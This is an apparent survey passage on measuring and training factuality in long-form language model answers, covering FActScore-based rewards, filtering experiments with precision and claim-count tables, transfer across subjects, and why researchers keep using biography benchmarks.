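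Lin and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers, selected by score, can work better than training it on more accurate answers from another source. Llama 2 7B scored 39.1% on biographies without retrieval and 55.4% with access to retrieved documents. When they trained the model to prefer the retrieval-based biographies over its own, its score fell to 23.5%. When they instead used FActScore to choose which of its own biographies it should prefer, its score rose to 41.6%. They suggest that the retrieved text contained facts the model hadn't learned, and that imitating it trained the model to state things it had no basis for. Human-written answers in a new field would therefore not be a safe substitute for an automatic metric, which is a good practical reason to want one.

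The cost of a metric matters even more in training than in testing. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and adjusts to earn more. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, considered FActScore too slow and expensive to supply each reward directly. They used it to label a smaller set of answers, with 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one, and trained a second model to predict those points. If a claim has a probability p of being true, adding it earns on average

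2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

points, which is positive only if p is above 60%. A model trained this way should leave out anything it is less than 60% sure of. A reward for precision alone would be stricter, because a claim then helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. The best strategy would be to write down the one fact the model is surest of and stop.

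Chen and colleagues used a simpler reward in 2025. A search step finds passages related to the answer, and a language model checks them for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise. Claims missing from the sources don't lower the reward, whether they are true or invented. Like the other rewards, this one could favour short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 20 claims earns the reward 36% of the time, and one with ten earns it 60%. A penalty for straying too far from the original model works against this, and Chen and colleagues report that the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same.

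Their method reduced the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B in long answers by 39.3%. When they used VeriScore as the reward instead, hallucinations fell less, and the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for their simpler reward. A metric that is tolerable for measuring answers can therefore be a poor training reward.

Whether such training appears to work can depend on the reference source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated several published methods and checked the resulting biographies twice, once against the web and once against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. Models trained with FLAME and with FactGRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored below the untrained model on the web check and above it on the Wikipedia check, though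 only FactGRPO's lead on Wikipedia was statistically significant. A team that used only Wikipedia would have reported a success, but the web check is probably more accurate, since the web also supported nearly everything that Wikipedia did.

The same study found that repeated claims still earn credit. One answer about Jessie Mae Brown Beavers received separate points for saying that she was "a community leader" and "an community leader". The Core filter from 2024 was designed to remove such duplicates, but it only helps if researchers use it.

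### Higher precision and fewer claims

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) give unusually full figures for what a model loses as its precision rises. They trained three small models on Wikipedia articles and on the models' own answers, and removed doubtful claims in two ways. The external filter keeps a claim if the Wikipedia article supports it. The internal filter is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal signals to predict whether a claim is true. Another model then merged the remaining claims into a new training text. The table shows the results for biographies by Mistral 7B.

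| Training text | Precision | Claims per answer | Prompts declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own answers, random filter | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The best method raised precision from 29.6% to 76.6%. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of the number of claims per 100 prompts. Training cut unsupported claims from about 4,390 to 170, a drop of 96%, and supported claims from about 1,850 to 570, a drop of 69%.

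Newman and colleagues deliberately shortened the training texts. The internal filter removes more claims than the external one, and shorter answers tend to be more accurate, so without a common length they couldn't have told whether better filtering or shorter text produced the gain. For each training example, they found the method that left the fewest claims and cut the other methods' texts to that number. If no claim survived, they replaced the text with an apology for not knowing much about the person. The models' short answers and refusals therefore result partly from the experiment's design rather than from optimizing for a high score.

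About half of the gain comes from these features. The random filter, which cuts the text to the same length without regard to truth, still raises precision by 23.8 points, compared with 47 for the probe. The other half comes from choosing the right claims, which is strong evidence that the probe detects something useful. The probe also beat the external filter by 7.1 points, even though the external filter should have had an advantage because it uses the same program and the same kind of article as the final evaluation.

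Whether the trained model is better depends on what a reader wants, and the choice of score can hide this. Training greatly improves precision, but not F1@K. With a target of 26 supported claims, the number Song and colleagues used for biographies, F1@K calculated from the averages is about 42% for the untrained model and 44% for the trained one. If each declined prompt counts as zero, the figures are 41% and 31%. Many readers would still prefer the trained model, since seven in ten of the untrained model's claims lacked support. Newman and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

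### Do the gains carry over?

A narrow choice of task would do little harm if training on biographies made models more accurate in every kind of writing. Newman and colleagues tested whether it does on two more datasets, one of book and film plots and one of medical terms. The table shows Mistral's precision after training on its own answers with the internal filter.

| Tested on | No training | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
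|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.6% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 56.8% |
| Plots | 13.6% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 54.1% |
| Medical terms | 34.6% | 53.6% | 52.0% | 68.8% |

Every score was better than the untrained model's. Training on biographies gave 80% of the gain on plots that training on plots gave, and 56% of the gain on medical terms that training on medical terms gave.

Part of what carries over may be a tendency to write less. After training on biographies, Mistral's answers about medical terms fell from 66 claims to 24. Newman and colleagues did not report a random filter for these comparisons, so the effect of length is unknown. On plots, precision rose by 46 points while answers stayed at ten claims, so length can't explain that gain. But Mistral's precision on plots was very low to begin with. Llama 2 started at 47.4% on plots and reached only 53.2% after training on biographies. After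 training on medical terms, it did slightly worse than with no training.

All three datasets come from Wikipedia. The people have Wikipedia pages, the plots are Wikipedia's summaries, and the medical terms come with Wikipedia articles. Most of the prompts are requests to describe one named thing. The results are decent evidence that gains carry over between subjects within this format, but not that they carry over to a memorandum that applies a rule to a client's case, or to advice that depends on a patient's record. Kang and colleagues' tests have the same limit because they used biography and plot prompts from Wikipedia-based datasets.

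*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* provides somewhat broader evidence. Chen and colleagues trained on varied questions from real users and found improvements on biographies, on the names in WildHallucinations and on two sets of short questions. On the short questions, the trained model mainly learned to say that it didn't know. That behavior is still useful and more likely to carry over to new fields than learned facts are, but Chen and colleagues did not test legal, medical or scientific writing with expert graders.

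The results for detectors are less encouraging. The detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.865 on questions from its own dataset and 0.354 on biographies. A second detector trained on the same data, LettuceDetect, fell from 0.833 to 0.198. Training a detector on whatever labels exist therefore doesn't guarantee that it works on other data. Detectors and writing models learn different things, so results for one don't predict results for the other.

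To test whether biographies are a good stand-in for other kinds of writing, researchers could train a model on biographies alone and have specialists grade its literature reviews or legal memoranda from before and after the training, without knowing which are which. A few hundred claims would be enough to detect a gain as large as the one Newman and colleagues found. The researchers would also need a version trained on randomly shortened text, to separate gains in accuracy from the effects of writing less.

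### Control, comparability and cost

Researchers could have good reasons to use biographies even if metrics were equally available for every kind of writing. The prompt is the same for every person, so if a model does worse on obscure people, the wording can't be the cause. Lin and colleagues gave this control as their first reason for using biographies in their pilot. When they moved on to general instructions, they had to separate requests that need facts, such as a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The biography task avoids that step and the errors it brings.

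Researchers also reuse tasks to make their results comparable. Using the same prompts and metric as earlier work lets readers see whether a new method is better, and reviewers are likely to ask for such a comparison. This can keep a task in use after the original reason for choosing it has gone. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, still cites the original arguments for using biographies.

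Gong and colleagues needed 3,302 training examples, with answers trimmed until their measured factuality passed a set level. Physicians could have scored medical answers instead, but even one round of grading per example would have cost far more than running a program. Control and comparability would also be possible in medicine or law if somebody paid for the labels. The cheap metric makes them affordable for biographies, so they mostly complement the metric as reasons for choosing that task.

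Once web-based checkers covered other subjects in 2024, Chen and colleagues reported WildHallucinations alongside biographies. Researchers who had used biographies only for lack of an alternative would have dropped them, and those who cared only about comparability would have ignored the new benchmarks. One paper is weak evidence, but its long-answer tests expanded to more kinds of named subjects, which the new tools made easy to check, and not to new kinds of writing.

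### General accounts of benchmark choice

This kind of reuse is common in machine learning. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch and colleagues traced which datasets papers used between 2015 and 2020. Research on a given task increasingly concentrated on the same few datasets, and many papers borrowed datasets made for a different task. Natural language processing was a partial exception. These findings make the continued use of the FActScore names unsurprising, but they don't show whether researchers choose datasets because they are easy to score.

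Jason Wei, SimpleQA's first author, argues in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The conditions he lists include an objective truth, checks that are fast and can be run in large numbers, little noise, and a score that can rank many answers to the same problem. Biographies meet these conditions reasonably well, but legal memoranda fail most of them. If he is right, models will improve fastest at the kinds of writing that programs can already check, and the gap between biographies and memoranda will widen even if nobody intends it. The essay does not study researchers' choices, however. The success of Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward also suggests that a finely graded score matters less than he supposes, at least when the finer score is noisy.

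In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that most influential benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by admitting it doesn't know, so it should always guess. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses three points, and guessing improves the expected score only if the model has a more than 75% chance of being right.

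FActScore has the opposite bias, since it leaves declined prompts out of its average. Newman and colleagues' best model declined 29.3% of its biographies without lowering its precision. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise would have counted each refusal as a failure. A developer who trained a model on one kind of score and tested it on the other could therefore see the same change in behaviour as a large improvement on one and a large decline on the other.
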